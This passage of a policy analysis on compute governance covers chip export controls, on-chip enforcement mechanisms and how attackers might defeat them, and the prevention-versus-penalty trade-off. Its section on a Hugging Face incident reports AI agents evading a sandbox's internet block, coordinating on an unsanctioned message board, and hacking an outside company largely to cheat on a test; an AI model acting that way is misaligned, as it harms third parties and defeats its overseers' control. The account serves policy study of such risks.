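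Share prices are weak evidence that the chips are good, because they reflect what investors expect, which may include government subsidies and a protected market. Huang also has an obvious interest in the argument. Senator John Kennedy told reporters, according to AP, that he didn't consider Huang an objective source because Huang was already immensely rich and wanted to be richer. Prosecutors describe buyers who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on smuggled Nvidia servers as recently as 2025. That suggests the buyers couldn't find an adequate replacement in China, although Nvidia's spokesperson said that Huawei's progress leaves Chinese buyers with no need to smuggle.

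The concern is stronger for the longer term. China might have built its own chip industry without any American controls, but the loss of Nvidia's products guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market in which to gain experience. American sellers can't withhold the chips those firms make, and the Bureau can't control them through licenses. A compute rule that relied on denying chips to Chinese developers would work only while Chinese chipmakers remained well behind. After that, the Chinese government would have to enforce it.

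## Limits built into chips

A seller loses control of a chip at delivery, but designers could build some of that control into the chip. Unlike export rules, such built-in limits would also apply to a domestic developer that bought its chips lawfully. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare these limits to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker. A fine for an unlicensed run is more like a demand for back taxes. The researchers concede that the hardware versions of their proposals aren't ready to deploy.

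In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" (research and development) are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas with no clear way to build them. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so chip makers may privately be further along.

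### Caps on full-speed connections

Training a large model spreads the work over many chips, which constantly exchange results. A connection cap would let each chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others. One proposal that Ansari describes would limit traffic outside the group to less than one gigabyte a second.

Suppose the firm in the standing example could link only 256 of its 2,000 chips at full speed. A single group of 256 would need about 39 months to finish the five-month run. Running a finished model takes far fewer than 256 chips, so the cap would not affect most everyday use, but it would hamper large scientific simulations.

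The cap works only while training needs fast links, and newer methods need them less. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. The machines in one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The firm could try to join eight groups over slow links in the same way. According to Ansari, nobody has calculated what speed limit would block the largest training runs while allowing lawful work on big clusters.

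### Licences that expire

An expiring licence gives each chip an allowance of computation that runs down with use. To renew it, the owner needs a digitally signed message from the licence issuer. The chip checks the signature against a key fixed in its circuits, so the owner can't forge a renewal without the issuer's secret signing key. In one scheme, a chip with a lapsed licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the firm's run would take more than 40 years. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

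Engineers have proposed several ways to build this. Petrie's design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if someone breaks in. This is easier to protect, but the whole design depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that already track the H100's operations and data traffic. But their designers meant them for debugging, and an owner can reach them through firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

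A chip's count of its own operations doesn't show how many other chips are working on the same model. Suppose each chip may perform 2.5 × 10^21 operations before renewal. A firm with 2,000 chips would run out at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the legal threshold of 10^25. With 4,000 chips, it could reach the threshold before any of them needed renewal. The issuer therefore has to know who owns each chip and set the allowance for all of the owner's chips together.

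At renewal, the issuer also has to decide whether the firm used its chips for training or for something harmless, such as answering customers' questions. Without a trustworthy log of what the chips did, the issuer would have to take the firm's word or send an inspector.

### Remote disabling and shared control

An issuer can disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Under a variant called region locking, the chip stops working unless it can show that it is in a permitted country. Alternatively, a chip could work normally until it receives a signed order to stop. Such an order could take effect at once, but an owner could block it by disconnecting the data centre from the internet. Disconnection doesn't help against an expiring licence, because the licence still runs out offline.

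If the regulator discovered the firm's run in the third month, it could switch off the chips without sending anyone to the site. A remote switch shortens the delay between discovery and shutdown but doesn't make discovery more likely.

Shared control would remove the need for discovery, because several parties would have to sign before a large run could start, much like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The firm couldn't begin without the regulator's signature, provided that the chips could detect the start of a large run, for instance by checking whether too many of them were linking up. Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists unsolved questions about who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one doesn't respond.

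Suppose five governments share control, and each responds to a request in time 95% of the time. If all five must sign, only 77% of approved runs start on schedule. If any three signatures are enough, nearly all approved runs start on schedule, but three governments can authorise a run that the other two consider dangerous.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

A full shutdown is a drastic response to a mere suspicion. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes circuits that slow a running chip in several steps. The design is mainly a defence against misbehaving AI models that can tamper with the software meant to restrain them, but a regulator could use the same circuits against a developer.

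The circuits restrict how quickly the chip gets its data. Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all of the chip's processing cores share. They shrink the cache, delay requests to it or limit how often it responds. Each core also has its own small memory, and the fourth control limits how many sections of it the core can use at once.

Ma and Forzani tested the controls on a simulated Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, as it ran calculations typical of language models. They measured reading a prompt and writing an answer separately because the two strain a chip in different ways. The table shows how much speed the chip lost at each control's strongest setting, which cut the resource to one eighth or multiplied the delay by eight.

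| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer | Time to settle when reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 clock cycles |
| Longer delay to reach the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | Not applicable |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Fewer memory sections per core | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

Even the slowest control settles in about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a conversion error.) No single control severely slows both kinds of work, so an authority would need at least two. Some pairs have more effect than their separate results suggest. For example, combining a smaller cache with slower main memory slowed prompt reading disproportionately.

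The controls were also fairly selective. Ma and Forzani ran six other programs, including scientific computing and graphics, and the three cache controls slowed them far less than they slowed the language-model calculations. The same was true of the memory control, except for one simulation program that relies on the same memory. Disabling whole cores slowed nearly everything. Each control would add no more than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip with billions of transistors.

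Ma and Forzani got these results from a simulator and didn't test a training run. Training, like prompt reading, multiplies large matrices, so the same controls would probably slow it too, though perhaps by a different amount. If training also lost 80% of its speed, the firm's run would take 25 months instead of five, unless the firm used 10,000 chips instead of 2,000.

A regulator that was unsure whether a developer had broken the rules could use a milder setting. If it halved the speed of the developer's chips during a month-long investigation, a wrongly suspected developer would lose about two weeks of work, and a guilty one would gain only two weeks of training. The design doesn't specify who may order the change. It also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access.

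### Location checks and workload logs

Location checks and workload logs provide evidence but don't limit what a chip does.

A location check can time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but making it seem closer is much harder. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check helps against smuggling but not against the firm in the example, whose chips are in its own data centre, where they are supposed to be.

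A workload log would record the kind and amount of computing. The H100 has a protected area that can sign statements about the software it runs without revealing the customer's data. When Ansari wrote, this protection didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and the firm's run uses 2,000 chips. A working log would give the regulator proof of the run. To stop the run, the regulator would have to read the log within five months and then shut down the chips by some other means.

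| Mechanism | Effect on the firm's run | What the regulator has to trust | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection cap | Slows it, or forces the firm to use slow links | That training still needs fast links | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on outside equipment |
| Expiring licence | Stops it when the allowance runs out | The issuer's key and its records of owners | Requires R&D |
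| Remote disabling | Stops it once the regulator knows | Timely detection and a secure key | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Several signatures | Keeps it from starting | The signatories and their keys | Speculative |
| Gradual slowing | Stretches it to perhaps 25 months | Whoever gives the order | Not rated; published later |
| Location check | Records nothing unusual | Software on the owner's servers | Near-term |
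| Workload log | Records it | Tamper-resistant counters | Requires R&D |

### The wait for new chips

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. The new chips would then take four years to become sufficiently widespread. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore take effect between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

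By then, governments may no longer be able to impose the limits. They can today because so few companies make advanced chips. Ansari projects that, in the pessimistic case, this leverage will have eroded by about 2032, as restricted countries build their own factories and training becomes easier to spread over many sites. In the optimistic case, it lasts until about 2036.

Chips already sold would still lack built-in limits. The firm needs only 2,000 of them, or one in 10,000 of the leading AI chips Epoch AI has counted. Even if 99% of those chips were no longer in use, the remaining 200,000 could carry out about a hundred runs of this size. The objection is weaker for bigger runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in five months would need nearly all 200,000 remaining chips in one project, and they would be competing with much faster new ones.

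### Attacks on the controls

A disabling mechanism gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole the signing key could renew licences that the issuer had refused, and someone who knocked out the issuer's servers could shut down lawful data centres. If licences last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates, a one-week outage would stop nearly a quarter of all chips. Longer licences would protect chip owners better, but a six-month licence would give the firm enough time to finish its run. The issuer could instead let chips with lapsed licences continue at a moderately reduced speed. This would limit the damage from an outage but be less effective against a violator.

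Owners may also tamper with their chips, and some are better able to do so than others. Ansari expects a commercial firm to attack mainly through software, by modifying firmware or disguising its work. Existing techniques, such as blocking unsigned firmware from loading, can counter much of this. A well-funded criminal group could disturb a chip's voltage at the right moment to corrupt the licence check, or infer secret keys from the chip's power use. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000-transistor blocks leave enough room for defences against such attacks.

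A state with a specialised laboratory can cut and rewire individual circuits. Ansari replies that it couldn't do this economically to thousands of chips. If a laboratory could convert five chips a day, the firm's 2,000 chips would take more than a year. This argument applies only to attacks that must be repeated on every chip. A flaw in the licence software might unlock all of them at once, and researchers have repeatedly broken the security of Intel's protected processor areas. A state could also plant a back door in an entire production run during design or manufacture.

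Ansari therefore recommends the more modest aim of ensuring that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later. This would help a treaty body catch a cheating member, but it would not stop a country that no longer cared about being caught.

### Who holds the key

The strongest political objection is that whoever can disable chips gains power over everyone who depends on them. The United States would probably hold this power at first, and could threaten to switch off another country's data centres in an unrelated trade dispute. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Some researchers who propose these controls accept that other countries would see fully automatic enforcement on the chip as a violation of their sovereignty.

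Proponents of these limits usually propose requiring the consent of several governments. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and expects other states to reject any design that gives one country control over the chips. Buyers who distrust whoever holds the keys to the chips may also prefer Chinese ones, even if they are slower.

The slowing circuits would also burden some lawful users. They spared most scientific programs in the simulation, but they would slow a hospital's language model as much as a dangerous one. An issuer could give small users a standing allowance that covers ordinary work and give licensed developers more. It would then have to watch for developers that pool many small allowances obtained under different names.

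### Nvidia's tracking software

So far, chip makers have adopted tools for monitoring chips but not for disabling them. NVIDIA (2026) launched its Fleet Intelligence software in May to monitor and optimise large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a program that sends readings such as temperature, power use and workload to a cloud service. The company had earlier developed a way to estimate which country a chip is in from signal delays, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). NVIDIA says its GPUs have no remote off-switch or built-in tracker.

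Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the software would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In November 2026, it reportedly made the software a condition for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, who get preferred access to its chips. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the software requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds".

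The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count of leading AI chips. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has announced no penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also has not said when the requirement starts.

The software runs on the H100, so location checks don't have to wait for new chips. However, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that only the two newer generations can prove their identity cryptographically. That proof could help inspectors detect replica servers, which prosecutors allege smugglers used to fool them in the case of the Thai buyer. But when a chip stops reporting, someone still has to find out whether it is smuggled, broken or offline.

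### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require security checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). That bill has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet released or passed the final version.

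The Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Huizenga's June *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be inside the chip. Periodic inspections, signed assurances from a trusted company that controls the chips, and location signals all count. The department may vary the requirement by region, keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

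The Act's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or a location check that needs new hardware. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) described the committee's earlier version as light regulation for the same reason. The Act would therefore mostly help the department detect smuggling and punish it under existing export law.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment, but its decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence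 supports his account. In any case, the department could choose inspections, which need no new technology.

The inspections may be too predictable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a layperson, points out that "periodic" visits need not be random or unannounced, so owners could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, and the committee changed this to a year. Improved ones might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passes, if at all. The June text is also weaker than the committee's on reporting. It permits the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism can't confirm, while the committee's text required the rule to include one.

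The June text also exempts chips in the United States, so the Act would neither stop nor record the training run in the example if the firm were American and trained its model there.

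## Which risks call for prevention

Chip denial and hardware limits burden many lawful users, so a government has to decide which dangers justify them. Sastry and colleagues would limit controls on compute to risks that penalties imposed afterwards can't handle adequately. Their argument for preventing such risks runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI disasters would do more harm than any violator could pay for.
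2. Some of that harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse.
3. The harm can begin before a developer releases its model, because the developer may already be using the model internally.
4. Penalties that follow the harm therefore come too late.
5. Compute is the input to AI that authorities can most easily track and withhold, so they should act through compute.

They hold this view cautiously. They call cutting off access to compute "a blunt instrument", and the paper's nineteen authors disagree about which measures, if any, would be desirable.

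### What the size of the harm implies

The firm in the standing example could pay only a fiftieth of the damage from a disaster. That is a good reason not to rely on liability, but it doesn't rule out a fine for the unlicensed run. The fine needed to deter the firm depends on what it gains from the run, so it would be the same if the disaster did ten times as much harm. But a larger disaster would make each failure of deterrence more harmful.

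The claim that penalties come too late has a similar gap. A fine paid after a disaster doesn't help the victims, but the threat of a fine can deter a firm before it rents its chips. Penalties come too late only for violators who ignored the threat, mainly people who have little to lose, are outside the reach of the courts or expect an enormous gain. The argument therefore holds only if some of these people could carry out a dangerous run. This is plausible for foreign developers who obtain smuggled chips and much less so for a criminal gang.

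Deaths are irreversible, but a developer can still withdraw a dangerous model if its weights haven't spread. Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, but smugglers have reportedly moved more than 100,000 restricted chips to China, and limits built into chips are years away.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on harm before release comes from an OpenAI test in July 2026 of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The company ran the models as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, inside isolated computer environments called sandboxes. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in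 scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models.

OpenAI never intended to release the research model, according to its technical report. Agents running that model, and some running GPT-5.6 Sol, executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board.

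| Date in 2026 | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent uses a stranger's exposed access token to look for a file on Hugging Face | Training |
| 26 May | Agents get around a block on internet access, and an internal team notices at about this time | Training |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue | Evaluation |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Evaluation |
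| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the breach public | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and links it to the breach | Evaluation |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | |

The Hugging Face breach shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model.

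The incident provides less evidence about harm during training, because the break-in happened during evaluation and the outside access that OpenAI describes from the May training runs was minor by comparison. But training helped to produce the behaviour. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. If OpenAI had stopped its training runs in late May and fixed these problems, it might have prevented the attack. In September an agent again reached an outside service during a training run, so harm during training is a realistic possibility, though the known cases have been small.

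The incident also does not show that anyone should have denied OpenAI its chips. OpenAI is a well-known American company, and a licensing authority would probably have approved its run. Isolating the agents more strictly and requiring OpenAI to stop at the first sign of escape would have addressed the problem more directly, and a licence could impose both as conditions. The damage was far less severe than the catastrophes that Sastry and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the incident is a poor guide to how its commercial products behave.

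Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents moving through the network, yet the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. This failure of detection should worry a regulator, because one that depended on OpenAI to recognise the danger would have learned of the break-in a week after it ended. The history of these warnings also rests mostly on the company's word. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

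The penalties may be small. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the company a public nuisance. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that the complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. No court has tested these claims. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000.

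California also wants the court to take away profits from the alleged practices and to order OpenAI to change those practices. Such an order would be preventive, but prompted by an earlier act. Shavell observes that people usually obtain injunctions after some behaviour has suggested danger, as when a neighbour's dogs prove ferocious. The state would have found it much harder to get an injunction in April, before there was anything to show a judge.

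### Telling dangerous runs from harmless ones

An authority that blocks training runs in advance has to choose which ones to block, and nobody can yet do this well. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would decide that an internal model is safe enough to help develop its successor, and by what criteria. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on AI self-improvement without a clearer definition of the term. Lorica describes himself as cautious about new regulation, but Sastry and colleagues accept much the same point when they write that withholding compute depends on reliable advance information about which projects are harmful.

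The running example shows how much depends on this information. Suppose 100 firms each want to carry out the same run, and exactly one of the models would cause the $100 billion disaster. If all of them train, they gain $50 billion and society loses $100 billion, so blocking them all is better by $50 billion, even though 99 of the models were harmless. But if each run's chance of disaster is 0.4% instead of 1%, the expected harm is only $40 billion and the ban costs society $10 billion. The break-even chance is 0.5%, and no regulator can estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

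A fairly crude test would help a great deal. Suppose it identifies 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A regulator who blocks only the flagged runs stops about eleven, ten of them harmless. The firms that go ahead gain about $45 billion, and the expected harm falls to $10 billion, for a net benefit of about $35 billion, compared with zero under a complete ban. If the test still wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs, it has to identify at least 55% of dangerous ones to beat the ban.

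But such a test has to work before the finished model exists. Regulators could examine smaller models built by the same method, or copies saved partway through training, but some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Until better tests exist, regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which training runs to examine, but not to decide which of them to forbid.

Wrongful blocking also does harm beyond the gains that the blocked firms lose. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy produces 10% of American output, and note that it grew partly because people could use computers without asking permission. They therefore propose regulating only industrial-scale AI compute. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips manufactured in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, and argue that no university lab or start-up would operate at 10^26 FLOP.

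A lower threshold affects more developers. At the H100 rental price Sastry and colleagues use, $5.60 an hour, the firm's 7 million chip-hours would cost about $40 million, which a well-funded start-up could raise. A government that blocks runs above 10^25 FLOP should therefore expect to turn away some small companies that might have challenged the largest developers. Sastry and colleagues recommend allowing judicial review and reassessing every threshold at least once a year.

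### Dangerous models that need little compute

Some dangerous work will stay below any practical threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Sastry and colleagues. At the speed in the report's running example, twenty H100s could do that much computing in five months. AlphaFold 2 is a useful scientific tool, but a harmful biological model might need just as little computing.

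People can also make a finished model more dangerous at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. The altered model then answered most requests for harmful information. A compute rule could have covered Meta, which had paid for the large training run, but not the people who later altered the model.

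This objection weakens the claim that authorities should act through compute, but they could still reach an important class of models that way. Although better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, the most capable models at any time are still likely to come from the few developers with the most compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may delay a capability's spread rather than prevent it. They want governments and developers to use the delay to build defences, and its main benefit is lost if nobody does.

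### Six cases

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft bill, sent to members of Congress by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that lists the dangers that would justify blocking a model. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only to avert a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

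Baker Botts adds that none of the incidents leading labs recently disclosed came near those limits. It is also unclear whether a judge would treat the 1% chance of disaster in the running example as a foreseeable risk. The bill's blocking power covers a model's release and use, but not its training. Anthropic has an interest in the limits because the bill would apply to its own models.

The table applies the tests from Sastry and colleagues' argument to the three dangers in the bill and to three others.

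| Case | Could the violator pay? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can it happen before release? | Does it take a very large run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | No | No | Yes, through theft or an insider | Not always |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes | Probably, for now |
| Loss of control over an AI system | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably |
| A rival state's military use | No court could make it pay | No | Yes | Not always |
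| Fraud and fake images | Often | Money yes, images rarely | Rarely | No |
| Late filing of a required report | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only if the duty depends on compute |

Prevention is the right approach for biological weapons, because a single use could kill many people and a terrorist who expects to die won't fear a fine. Governments could remove one source of help in making these weapons by preventing the unlicensed training of powerful general models, and another by requiring strict security for the weights of licensed ones. These measures would do little about specialised models that need only twenty chips, so governments would also have to control later steps, such as the purchase of laboratory materials.

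Large-scale cyberattacks call for a mixture of prevention and punishment. A developer should have to isolate and monitor its agents before it tests them, and pay a fine if it doesn't, even if they attack nobody. Withholding chips from every developer of models capable of these attacks would be excessive, because defenders need capable models too and victims can usually rebuild their systems. Hugging Face, for example, replaced its stolen credentials. This judgement is least certain for attacks on hospitals or power grids, which could kill people. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become comparably capable soon, and rules for the leading laboratories won't restrain someone who has downloaded an open-source model.

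Loss of control is the clearest case for stopping a training run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues warn that a model in internal use could access private code and its own weights if its developer has neglected security. The most capable systems also require the most compute, which makes them easier to find and block. The case for prevention is weak on how likely loss of control is. The agents in July evaded controls to do well on a test, but OpenAI later shut their model down, so the incident is not an example of a system that people could not stop. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in a million will see little reason to block a $500 million run.

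Prevention is also the only real option against a rival state's military use of AI, because no court can fine the state and threatening its data centres risks a war. But prevention mostly delays that use, since a large country can develop its own chips, and export controls give it more reason to do so. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised military systems use too little compute for these controls to catch. They also list increased geopolitical tension among the side effects.

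Fraud and fake images should be handled with penalties for the people who commit or knowingly assist the offence. By early 2024, the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 could already run on a phone, though slowly, so preventing its use by controlling compute would mean policing phones. Penalties work poorly when the offender is anonymous or abroad, and the victim of a fake sexual image may never get every copy removed. These are good reasons to make websites take such images down quickly, but they don't justify restrictions on data-centre chips.

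Regulators should normally punish a late report with a fine that grows with each day of delay, because the developer is known, can pay, and can still file the report. The laws that AEI compares in California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on reports from developers. A fine may be too slow if the report concerns a danger that is still developing. If a law had required OpenAI to report its agents' escape in May, a report in August would have come too late to help prevent the July attack. In such cases, a regulator should be able to suspend the affected work until the report arrives.

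### Ten would-be violators

The value of prevention also depends on how many developers are undeterred by penalties. Suppose ten developers want to carry out a prohibited run, and penalties deter eight of them. The other two start five-month training runs. The regulator has a 10% chance of discovering each run in any month, so each has a 59% chance of finishing. On average, 1.18 runs finish (2 × 0.59). Enforcement costs $0.1 billion.

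A system of prevention without penalties deters nobody, so all ten make an attempt. If the leak rate is 5%, half a run finishes on average. This system costs $0.9 billion, including lawful work that it blocks by mistake. With H for the expected harm from each finished run, in billions of dollars, the totals are

sanctions: 1.18 × H + 0.1

prevention: 0.5 × H + 0.9.

If each finished run does $1 billion of expected harm, as in the standing example, sanctions cost society $1.28 billion and prevention costs $1.4 billion. At $10 billion of expected harm, sanctions cost $11.9 billion and prevention costs $5.9 billion. The two cost the same when the expected harm is about $1.2 billion per finished run.

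| System | Runs that finish | Total at $1 billion per run | Total at $10 billion per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 1.18 | $1.28 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Prevention, 1% leak rate | 0.1 | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Prevention, 5% | 0.5 | $1.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Prevention, 10% | 1 | $1.9 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Prevention, 20% | 2 | $2.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

Once the leak rate passes 11.8%, prevention lets more runs finish than sanctions do. Because it also costs more, it is then the worse choice no matter how severe the harm. Before choosing prevention for a severe risk, a government should therefore assess how well its preventive measures work. The leak rate for chip exports is unknown, and the evidence from smuggling cases gives no reason to assume that it is as low as 5%.

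The result at $1 billion per run also depends heavily on how many developers sanctions fail to deter. If that number were three instead of two, sanctions would cost $1.87 billion, more than prevention at a 5% leak rate. If it were one, sanctions would cost $0.69 billion, and even at $10 billion per run the two systems would cost almost the same. Better screening could change the ranking too. If it halved the cost of prevention, the total for prevention at $1 billion per run would fall to $0.95 billion.

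The comparison leaves out what violators gain from their runs. If each finished run is worth $500 million to the violator and that gain counts as a benefit to society, the totals for runs that each cause $1 billion in harm fall to $0.69 billion under sanctions and $1.15 billion under prevention. This strengthens the case for using sanctions against moderate harms, but it makes little difference when each run causes $10 billion in harm.

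A government can also use both systems, at a combined cost of $1 billion. Sanctions still deter eight developers, and the other two have to get past the preventive measures. But those two are probably the most skilled at evasion. Suppose all leaks come from them, so that each gets through 25% of the time and the average across all ten is still 5%. Then about 0.3 runs finish (2 × 0.25 × 0.59). The total is about $1.3 billion at $1 billion per run, practically the same as for sanctions alone. At $10 billion per run, it is just under $4 billion, a third less than for prevention alone.

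### Early rules and later liability

Most safety law combines methods. In one of Shavell's examples, a restaurant must pass an inspection before opening, and an inspector can penalise it later for failing to mark its exits. Economists have studied when such combinations do better than either method alone.

Shavell (1984) modeled firms that differ in how dangerous they are. A regulator who can't tell them apart has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability lets each firm act on what it knows about its own risk, but firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. He concluded that it is often best to use both, so that the standard sets a minimum and liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more. The standard can then be lower than it would have to be without liability.

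Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They considered firms that don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty can lead a firm to take too little care, which a minimum standard corrects. It is then best to use the standard and liability together, with the standard again set lower than it would be under regulation alone. If uncertainty makes a firm overcautious instead, the minimum adds nothing.

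Suppose two licensed developers each have $2 billion. One developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and the other's has a 10% chance. A $50 million safeguard would remove the risk from either model. It is worth buying for the second model, where it prevents $100 million of expected harm, but not for the first, where it prevents $20 million. A regulator who can't tell the models apart could require the safeguard for both, for a net benefit of $20 million. Under liability, only the second developer would buy the safeguard, for a net benefit of $50 million.

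Now suppose that each model also has a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, and that another safeguard, costing $100 million, would prevent it. Liability for the disaster would cost a developer at most $20 million on average, so neither developer would buy the safeguard voluntarily. The regulator should make the safeguard a condition of the licence and leave the ordinary accident to the courts.

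This division of labour suits developers that apply for licences and have money to lose. It adds little against a firm that trains in secret, because liability is too weak to deter such a firm. Preventive measures combined with fines for attempts are useful against prohibited training runs.

### Access that depends on past conduct

Regulators can also withdraw approval after granting it, an option that Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) consider alongside approval and liability in *Regulation with Experimentation*. Compute suits this approach because a developer needs it continuously. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could make access to large amounts of compute conditional on compliance, for instance by asking for a model's audit results before a big deployment. A provider could cut off access quickly if it found signs of a violation. Sastry and colleagues would have the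 government set the conditions, since a provider earns more by granting too much access than too little.

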